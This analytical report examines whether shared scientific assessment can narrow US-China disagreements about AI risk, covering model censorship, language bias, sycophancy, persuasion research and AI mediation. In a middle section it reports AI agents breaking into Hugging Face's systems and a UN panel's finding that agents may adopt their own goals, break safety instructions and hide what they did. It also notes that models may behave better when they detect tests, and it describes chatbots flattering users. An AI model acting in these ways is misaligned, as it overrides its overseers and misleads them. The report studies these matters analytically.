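Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the American government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, and the government decides through a classified process which models qualify. Tanner and colleagues report that one of its agencies also has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. American officials may therefore know things about these models that neither the UN panel nor the Chinese government can check. This fragmentation comes from unequal access to models, not from news habits or social media, and a better scientific panel could not remove it without the same access.

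AI risk is also hard to assess because a model may behave better when it detects a test, whereas carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Open-weight models reduce the problem somewhat, because anyone with the right equipment can study them. The Singapore Consensus estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Scientists in any country can therefore study models about as capable as those the leading companies had up to a year earlier, but they can't see how those companies trained their own models or the results of their tests.

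### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 21 September, the UN panel announced its first thematic brief, which is about the break-in, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned that this could happen when an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, is capable of pursuing that goal, and is in surroundings that allow it to. In his view, all three conditions were present in the breach.

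The panel offered two explanations. The more ordinary one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Both may have contributed, but they call for different remedies. If carelessness was the main cause, companies could prevent a repeat with precautions they already understand, but if training was, those precautions might fail against a more capable agent. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a reason for confidence either.

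Two news outlets emphasized different aspects of OpenAI's hacking incidents. The Associated Press covered the public argument over how far such agents act on their own, while The Straits Times, in Singapore, mentioned the intrusions when explaining what American and Chinese officials might discuss. Their accounts don't conflict on the facts, but two English-language outlets are too few to show how media around the world saw the incidents.

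In the same month as the brief, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Officials could use it to discuss another breach without first settling whether carelessness or training had caused the last one.

The episode is encouraging for supporters of independent assessment. Within months, a panel with American, Chinese and Russian members had published an analysis of a serious failure at an American company. Under the IPCC's rules, the American delegation could have blocked any summary sentence that embarrassed the company, and other delegations could have held up the text in return. But the panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so it would probably exclude a case in which agents broke into a military network and a government had to decide whether a rival had sent them.

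### What experts and the public fear

The most detailed recent survey of experts is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how likely various levels of harm were over the next five years for each of 24 risks in their areas of knowledge.

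The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With sensible and affordable precautions, they put that chance at about 12%.

These numbers may not reflect shared alarm, because the definition of catastrophe was broad. It included more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Two governments could both accept a 10% estimate while one was thinking of a pandemic and the other of large insurance losses. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

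The experts also each chose the three risks they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, a breakdown in people's shared sense of what is true, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%.

If the experts had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Loss of consensus reality therefore worries experts more than most of the risks on the list, although almost four in five left it out of their top three. The question was about harm in general, so the result does not show that the experts who chose it expect it to prevent agreements between states.

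Only about a quarter of the experts picked the top choice, which Saeri and colleagues call dispersion rather than consensus. The experts had read one another's reasoning and still worried about different things, so a lack of shared information cannot fully explain their disagreement. The AI researchers in the older survey that informed the race model were also divided.

Surveys of the public are harder to compare because the questions differ. When Tsinghua University's security centre surveyed Chinese adults in 2025, about 30% rated uncontrolled advanced AI as a high or very high threat to China. In June 2026, Pew asked Americans which country was ahead in AI and how much it mattered to lead, so the two surveys do not show which public is more afraid. In the Pew survey, Republicans placed more importance than Democrats on the United States leading.

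### Do the gaps follow national borders?

In January 2026 Ressa warned that countries cannot cooperate without the same facts. In July she told reporters that what surprised her most about the panel was that "the hardest part was not the differences between nations". She said scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. She has reason to present her own panel as a success, and people who join an international panel are probably more willing to agree than those who don't. Even so, her account is testimony against the simplest version of a worry she herself holds.

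Security specialists report something similar. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial American-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security and describes shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. Chinese state media have also reported the scientists' gravest warnings to foreign readers. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from Xinhua's English service, quoted Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This does not show what people in China read about the report in Chinese.

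The clearest disagreements about the facts are among experts who have access to much the same research. The Delphi study cannot rule out that experts also disagree along national lines, because 79% of its participants came from Europe or North America. To find out, researchers would have to ask large numbers of Chinese and American experts the same questions.

National differences are easier to see in what governments do with an assessment. The United States rejects the UN as a venue for assessing AI risk, even though two Americans sit on the UN panel and American companies helped to review the safety report. China endorses the panel and steers it towards capacity-building, even though senior Chinese scientists on the Singapore steering committee put their names to research priorities that include loss of control. Some leading experts in the two countries agree more with each other than with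 their own government's public position.

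## How can AI systems push countries' pictures of the facts apart?

The members of the UN panel could argue over the same evidence until they agreed, but most people learn about the world second-hand, and increasingly through AI. Şimşek (2026) reports in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* that 24% of the general population used AI search tools weekly in December 2025, as did 40% of adults under 25. When Google shows an AI summary above its results, people are only about half as likely to click through to a source. If AI systems in two countries gave different answers, the countries' citizens, and eventually their officials, could come to believe different things.

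### Models from different countries

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A government can influence both stages. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and developers must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

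Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The American models refused at most 2.8%. One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

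Censorship rules are a plausible cause of the gap in refusals. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which would be odd if the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the rules took effect. But its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate, and Pan and Xu say their comparison cannot prove the cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that averages for a whole country also depend on which models researchers pick, so they gave each of ten models versions of the same request that differed in one detail. Chinese models refused a political request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests that would help people organise more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the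 organising was peaceful and supported the government. If this pattern holds, a Chinese model would be more likely to refuse to help plan a march in Beijing about AI safety than to refuse to explain why AI might be dangerous.

When models do answer, their answers also differ. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. For example, Google's model favoured people associated with progressive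 causes more than other American models did.

Chinese and American models barely differ on general moral questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave 20 models standard questionnaires about values. All of them, including the Chinese ones, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly. So Chinese and American models seem to differ mainly in how they treat politics, especially Chinese politics.

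That limits how much these models can add to fragmentation. People in China who ask a chatbot about Liu Xiaobo face a barrier that already existed in their search engines. The effect on AI safety would be larger if the dangers of AI became politically sensitive, as happened with disease. In a case study in *DeepSeek for healthcare*, DeepSeek repeated official positions on public health and, when the researchers raised the Chinese government's past failings, recommended a focus on "positive achievements". A serious accident at a Chinese AI company could become just as sensitive, but none of these studies tested how models would describe such an accident.

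### The same model in different languages

An American company's model can absorb a foreign government's views without anyone intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese text that developers use for training. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. State media are likely to end up in such collections because they are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge.

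Waight and colleagues tested whether state-scripted articles change a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on them. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they had nine people compare answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had given to the same questions in Chinese and English, without telling them which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%.

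The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, the less free a country's press was, the more pro-government models' answers were in the local language than in English. The team later repeated several of the tests on newer models and got similar results.

These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable than the other, but not by how much. China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so the slant in ChatGPT's Chinese-language answers mostly reaches Chinese speakers elsewhere. Pan and Xu found that refusals depended much more on the model's country of origin than on the language of the question.

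The language of a prompt can affect a model's advice as well as its descriptions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to attack a defenceless opponent. When the strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet recommended it 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. In contested scenarios, the rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. Two governments that consulted the same model in different languages might therefore receive opposite advice. But five of the nine models showed no language effect, because they recommended a strike in nearly every case. The prompts were also deliberately amoral, so the rates are a poor guide to the advice a real official would get.

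### What models answer about AI risk

The differences so far concern politics, but Kauk (2026) asked models directly about the danger of AI in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In November 2026, 241 models from 33 developers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

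Chinese models gave slightly higher estimates than American ones. After adjusting for price, release date and other features, Kauk found that their odds were 1.25 times as high. If an American model answered 10%, a comparable Chinese model would answer about 12%. Models that cost ten times as much had odds 1.29 times as high, so a Chinese model that cost a tenth as much as an otherwise similar American one would give almost the same answer (1.25/1.29 ≈ 0.97). Models from both countries overwhelmingly named loss of control as the most likely cause.

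Chinese and American models agree far more closely on this question than human experts do, but this does not mean they have worked out the true risk. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, since 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, researchers or other human opinion, and the models may all be repeating the same published numbers. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among people.

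The test was also narrow. Kauk asked only in English, so he could not have detected the kind of language effect that Waight and colleagues found. His question was abstract, but governments are more likely to clash over who caused an incident or whether a rival is keeping its promises. Those questions involve the political subjects on which Chinese and American models differ. A better test would describe one AI incident, change only the country responsible, and ask Chinese and American models about it in both English and Chinese.

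### Propaganda written for chatbots

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, which gives propagandists a reason to write for chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which runs about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Few people read them, and one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call publishing propaganda for chatbots to pick up "LLM grooming".

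The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez questioned ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims about 33% of the time, corrected them about 48% of the time, and gave no clear answer the rest of the time.

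The auditors got that 33% by asking about stories they had chosen because the network had promoted them, and ordinary users seldom ask about those stories. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a small test and found little evidence of grooming. When chatbots did refer to Kremlin-linked sites, the researchers attributed it to data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover. If only propaganda sites mention an obscure rumour, a chatbot that searches for it will find no other sources to cite.

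The two explanations are compatible, since someone could deliberately fill a void. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes how false stories first saturate fringe websites and then reach AI systems through the wider web. But if voids are the main problem, most answers are safe and the danger is concentrated in new or obscure subjects.

Chatbots would often have few reliable sources to draw on in the first hours after an AI incident. If AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, there might be no technical report, no company statement and only a few news articles for several hours. In that time, a prepared propaganda network could publish hundreds of pages blaming the American government, and chatbots could repeat its version to anyone who asked. The officials deciding whether the intrusion was an attack would have other sources, but legislators and journalists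 might not. The Chinese and American governments could reduce the risk by quickly publishing what they knew.

This kind of propaganda may not drive countries apart. An American who believes a Pravda story has moved closer to what Russian state media tell Russians and further from what other Americans believe. The direct effect is to divide people within the target country, which matters to diplomacy mainly because it makes international agreements harder to get accepted at home.

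### Flattery and personalisation

Even a model trained only on reliable sources can mislead people by agreeing with them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that support their own opinions. A chatbot may also infer a user's politics from earlier conversations or the wording of a question. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* studied this problem in Brazilian politics and uses the phrase "personalized echo chambers" in its title to describe the result. Surveys of news habits gave only weak support to the older claim that social media creates echo chambers, but a chatbot, unlike a newspaper or television channel, can adapt to one person.

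Flattery from chatbots could weaken the effect of a shared assessment by making officials harder to persuade. Suppose one official puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 5%, another puts it at 35%, and each gives their own opinion the same weight as one good report. A joint scientific report then gives an estimate of 20%. If both officials average it with their own view, they move to 12.5% and 27.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 15. Now suppose each had first discussed the subject with a chatbot that agreed with them but gave them no new information, and had treated its agreement as equal to three more reports. Their old views would then have four times the weight of the new report, so they would move only to 8% and 32%, leaving a gap of 24 points.

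Flattery pushes individuals apart, but it would push governments apart only if officials on each side already leaned in different directions. They probably do on each other's intentions, though perhaps not on the danger of AI. Most people in the 2025 Chinese survey thought that the United States was trying to contain their country, and a chatbot that flattered them would agree. Kauk's test could not detect this because the models were given no information about the person asking. Evidence from one country's domestic politics also does not show that flattery has changed what any government believes about another.

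### Persuasion and fake evidence

People can also use AI to change minds deliberately. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* reviews research which found that AI-written messages measurably shift people's attitudes on political issues, about as much as human-written arguments do. Later work extended this finding to elections. If AI persuades about as well as a person does, its main effect is to make propaganda cheaper. A government that could once afford only a few hundred propagandists who wrote good Portuguese can now produce as much propaganda as it likes in any major language.

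Cheaper persuasion can divide countries when each side hears mostly from its own government, or when a third party tells each that the other cannot be trusted. It could also bring them closer together, as might happen if campaigners used it to warn both Americans and Chinese about loss of control. The experiments measure the attitudes of ordinary people, usually on domestic issues, whereas a few senators or party officials may decide the fate of an AI agreement. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion has changed a state's position in a negotiation.

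Fake evidence is a more direct threat to verification. According to Şimşek, AI makes convincing falsehoods cheaper to produce, while checking them remains slow, expensive and technically demanding. Suppose an office that monitors AI incidents can investigate 20 reports a day. If 20 arrive and one is genuine, the office will find it that day. If AI-generated fakes raise the total to 200 and the office cannot tell at first sight which reports are fake, its chance of finding the genuine one that day falls to 10%. The US-China incident channel could help, because a message sent through it would at least come from the other government.

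Good fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. If everyone knows that AI can fabricate server logs, recordings and photographs, a government caught breaking an agreement can call the proof a forgery. Its own public might believe the denial even if foreign intelligence services did not. The usual defence is to collect evidence with instruments that both sides have agreed in advance to trust.

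### National models

Some governments want "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computers that their own country controls. They may want it for reasons unrelated to information, such as creating jobs or preventing another country from cutting off their access. But Buyl and colleagues suggest that their findings may also persuade governments to support home-grown models that better reflect local views, particularly where existing models handle the main language poorly. If many countries did so, their citizens would consult AI systems built to reflect different views.

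The same study gives an early indication of how different such models could be. On its map of political leanings, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia were at the conservative and nationalist extreme. Teuken, which a German project designed to reflect European values, was an outlier at the progressive end when it answered in French and Spanish. The researchers discarded descriptions that did not match the person's Wikipedia entry, but these models were far smaller than the leading American ones, so weaker abilities may still explain some of their unusual answers.

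National models can also omit more information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked in Russian. Some apparent refusals in the study were only statements that the model had no information about the person, so the refusal rates may overstate deliberate censorship.

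We don't know whether national models would disagree about the danger of AI. Only 3 of the 33 developers in Kauk's test were from outside the United States and China. National models also have some advantages. If every country relied on the same two or three models, they would share a picture of AI risk, including its mistakes. A country that has built its own model also has engineers who can judge other people's claims about AI. The UN panel found that even many advanced economies lack this expertise.

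### Chinese models in American products

Some governments are trying to build their own models, but companies are choosing foreign ones. Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Most leading Chinese developers release open weights. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that Alibaba's Qwen models had become the largest family on Hugging Face.

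In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese AI models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that Airbnb has built Alibaba's models into its customer support, and that Anysphere based its main coding model on one from Moonshot. DoorDash had authorised several families of Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, attributes the models' appeal to price, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models. Most of those requests went to Chinese models, which therefore handled more than 30% of OpenRouter's American traffic. OpenRouter's customers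 may care more about price than most, but its figures also exclude companies that run the models on their own machines.

Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two chairs, told Semafor that such models "are trained by China's censorship regime" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Whether a downloaded model is still censored depends on how the developer implemented the censorship. A download of the weights doesn't include filters on the developer's servers, but it does include any tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the model. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two, but they found that even open-weight models refused more often when a request concerned China, which suggests that some restrictions remain after download.

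The restrictions can affect questions that don't seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A travel company could get the same refusal without knowing why. But most of the known American uses are in customer service and programming, where few people ask about politics. Uren considers the House report vague about the specific risks and thinks the greater risk is that American developers will lose the market. The committees' July announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), likewise described an inquiry into national security, cybersecurity and the economy, and did not list what Americans might learn or fail to learn from the models.

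Americans' use of Chinese models counts against fragmentation, because Americans and Chinese who consult the same model receive more similar information, even if it omits some of the same facts for both. Influence also runs in the other direction. The House report accuses Chinese developers of distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. If they do this on a large scale, it could help explain why Chinese models express American values and give estimates of AI risk that resemble American ones.

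The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. China already blocks ChatGPT. If Congress agreed, officials in both countries would rely more completely on domestic models than ordinary American consumers do. Both governments have sound security reasons to keep a rival's software out of their networks. Relying on domestic models probably does little harm to coordination while officials use AI for routine work, but the harm would grow if they began to rely on it to interpret the other side's behaviour.

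## Can AI systems bring countries' pictures of the facts closer?

Chinese and American models gave Kauk similar estimates of the danger from AI, so people in both countries who ask chatbots about it might end up with more similar beliefs than if they relied on their news media. AI could also narrow the gaps more directly, by talking people out of false beliefs, drafting statements that opposing sides can accept, or translating and summarising evidence for negotiators.

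### Common tools and common answers

More than a billion people have adopted large language models, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), and a few American and Chinese companies make most of the leading ones. Around the 2024 British election, 32% of chatbot users asked one for information relevant to their vote, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

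Studies disagree about whether chatbots give different users the same answers. Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that all the most widely used chatbots nudged people from extreme positions towards moderate ones that experts tend to share. But in *AI Pandering*, researchers had AI programs pose as users with various political views, and the chatbots moved towards the user's initial opinion in 60–90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. Both findings could be right, since a chatbot might pull extremists partway to the centre and still give left-wing and right-wing users different answers.

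The choice of chatbot matters too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants on Catalan independence using simulated users with different loyalties. One assistant's answers averaged 1.7 with strong unionists and 9.8 with strong supporters of independence, where higher scores favour independence, though mostly after the user had pressed it for an answer. Grok leaned unionist with everyone. People may also pick a chatbot that suits their views. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checks.

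AI models' answers also vary by language, even on uncontroversial facts. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) assembled 60,000 facts in 12 languages to study why models often fail to give a fact in one language that they can give in another. Extra training made the answers more consistent, but the gains from the most effective method did not carry over to questions that models answered in their own words. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found the same inconsistency in three American models and a Chinese one.

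Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

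This is a serious objection to convergence through common tools, because agreement between models can look like confirmation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors, *r*, averaged 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

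$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With three models and *r* = 0.77, the result is about 1.2. A government that consulted all three would learn little more than it would from one. The human forecasters' combined predictions were also much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend on the baseline chosen. Some questions are hard for everyone, so an analyst who accounts for difficulty will find less excess agreement than one who doesn't.

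It is less clear that using AI makes people's own views more alike. Spiro tested whether human forecasters moved towards the models' predictions after ChatGPT appeared. The study found no shift beyond what new evidence explained, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that contestants in programming competitions now write more similar code but still solve problems in ways as varied as before. Neither study compared people in different countries.

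A rival government also has good reason to distrust such convergence. The company that runs a popular chatbot can change its answers for all users at once, and the company's government may be able to order the change. Open-weight models offer some protection, because a foreign ministry can keep a fixed copy on its own computers, though any censorship built into the model would remain.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

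The best evidence that AI can correct beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

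To find out why it worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 1,290 Americans and changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
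| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the original conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. A single message tailored to the participant's evidence produced about 79% of the effect. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less.

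These participants held beliefs that plenty of public evidence contradicts. Such evidence also contradicts some mistaken beliefs about AI, such as an exaggerated idea of how far ahead China is, and a chatbot could correct them with test results. It could not correct beliefs about the probability of losing control of advanced AI in the same way, because experts have no settled answer. It also could not establish whether a government had concealed an accident if the evidence was secret.

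The same technique can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argue for or against it. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions. When instructed to use only accurate arguments, the standard version still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. People were not much better at resisting falsehood than truth, so whether the AI raised or lowered belief depended on what the developer allowed and what the operator asked for.

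It is less clear whether people discount a source they distrust. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when participants knew their partner was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was human. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially on matters that affect them personally.

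*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) is the closest test of international distrust. In the study, 403 Americans debated government surveillance or social media with a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese, though it was GPT-4o in both cases. Participants rated the supposedly Chinese chatbot lower on qualities such as good intentions, but it changed their minds just as much.

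An accurate chatbot could therefore correct beliefs in a rival country whose people distrust its maker. But this gives the rival's government a reason to block it, since officials cannot count on citizens to ignore foreign propaganda. An official who must defend a position to colleagues may also be harder to persuade than a paid volunteer discussing social media.

Chatbots might also correct what each side believes about the other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 American partisans spent ten minutes with a chatbot that presented the opposing party's views on environmental policy. Their beliefs about that party became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and they felt slightly warmer towards it. A similar chatbot could explain to American legislators how Chinese officials see export controls. Researchers could check the experiment's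 chatbot against surveys of real partisans, but nobody can survey the Chinese leadership. Beijing would also have little reason to accept an American company's version of its views.

### Drafting statements both sides can accept

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that writes statements for groups whose members disagree. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in five steps:

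1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The group then ranks the leading drafts itself to choose a winner.
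5. Everyone writes a private critique of the winner, and the system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, on which the group votes again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They preferred the revised statement to the first winning one 64–68% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

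The comparison with humans was modest. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a promised bonus, not professionals, and they had no round of critiques. Everyone lived in Britain, and nobody had to carry out what the group agreed.

In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that the simulated election contributed most to the system's success. The system's designers can change the voting rule, for example to give minorities more weight, although the revised statements in the original experiments already gave minority opinions more than their proportional share. In a negotiation between states, the choice of rule would itself be a political dispute, since a rule that counts every country equally would suit small states better than Washington or Beijing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*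 (2026) also cites the scholar Volpe's objection that a system that aims for consensus may interfere with people's freedom to reason together.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used a related method with people on both sides of a violent conflict. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes their work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues and then a joint one. Participants wrote anonymous answers and voted on one another's.

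Konya and colleagues selected answers in two ways, one of which scored each answer by its support in the group that liked it least. If 95% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, it scores 40. A statement with 75% and 70% support scores 70 and ranks higher, although its average support is only slightly greater. GPT-4 then combined the best answers into clear statements, human experts reviewed them, and the participants voted on them. The final statements, which included demands to world leaders, had at least 84% support on every side.

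This shows that people on opposing sides of a war can use AI to write a joint text, but there was no comparison group to show whether they needed AI to do it. The participants were peacebuilders from civil society who already wanted to find agreement, and they did not represent governments. The United Nations has brought the method closer to official diplomacy, running more than 60 online dialogues on the same platform, including some during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Participants in those dialogues respond to and vote on statements, and a language model may or may not write the result.

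People need to trust a mediator like this less than a chatbot that teaches them facts, because they can read the final statement and reject it. But they see only the drafts the model writes. If its developer had trained it to avoid criticising a government, it might never propose the wording that both sides would have liked best. Governments could reduce this risk by having a model from each country write drafts and putting all of them to a vote. By Fearon's argument, governments would still have a reason to misreport their preferences to the models.

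### Translating and summarising for negotiators

AI could help scientific panels keep up with research in many languages. That would ease two problems such panels have faced: evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, and poorer countries have too few experts. Tests in other sciences suggest that AI still needs expert supervision.

In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), specialists in the environmental effects of products found incorrect or misleading information in 37.2% of models' answers. The figure ranged from 25% for the best models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. One error was enough to count against a long answer, but one error could also mislead a negotiator. Newer models may do better.

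*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three more recent tools on 102 articles about weather. The tools cited 27, 41 and 79 of the articles. One claimed "absolute consensus" on a point that an expert reviewer disputed, another reversed the temperature of an air current, and one repeated a mistake from the articles. Overconfidence would be especially harmful in a report on AI risk, where much of the disagreement is about how certain the evidence is.

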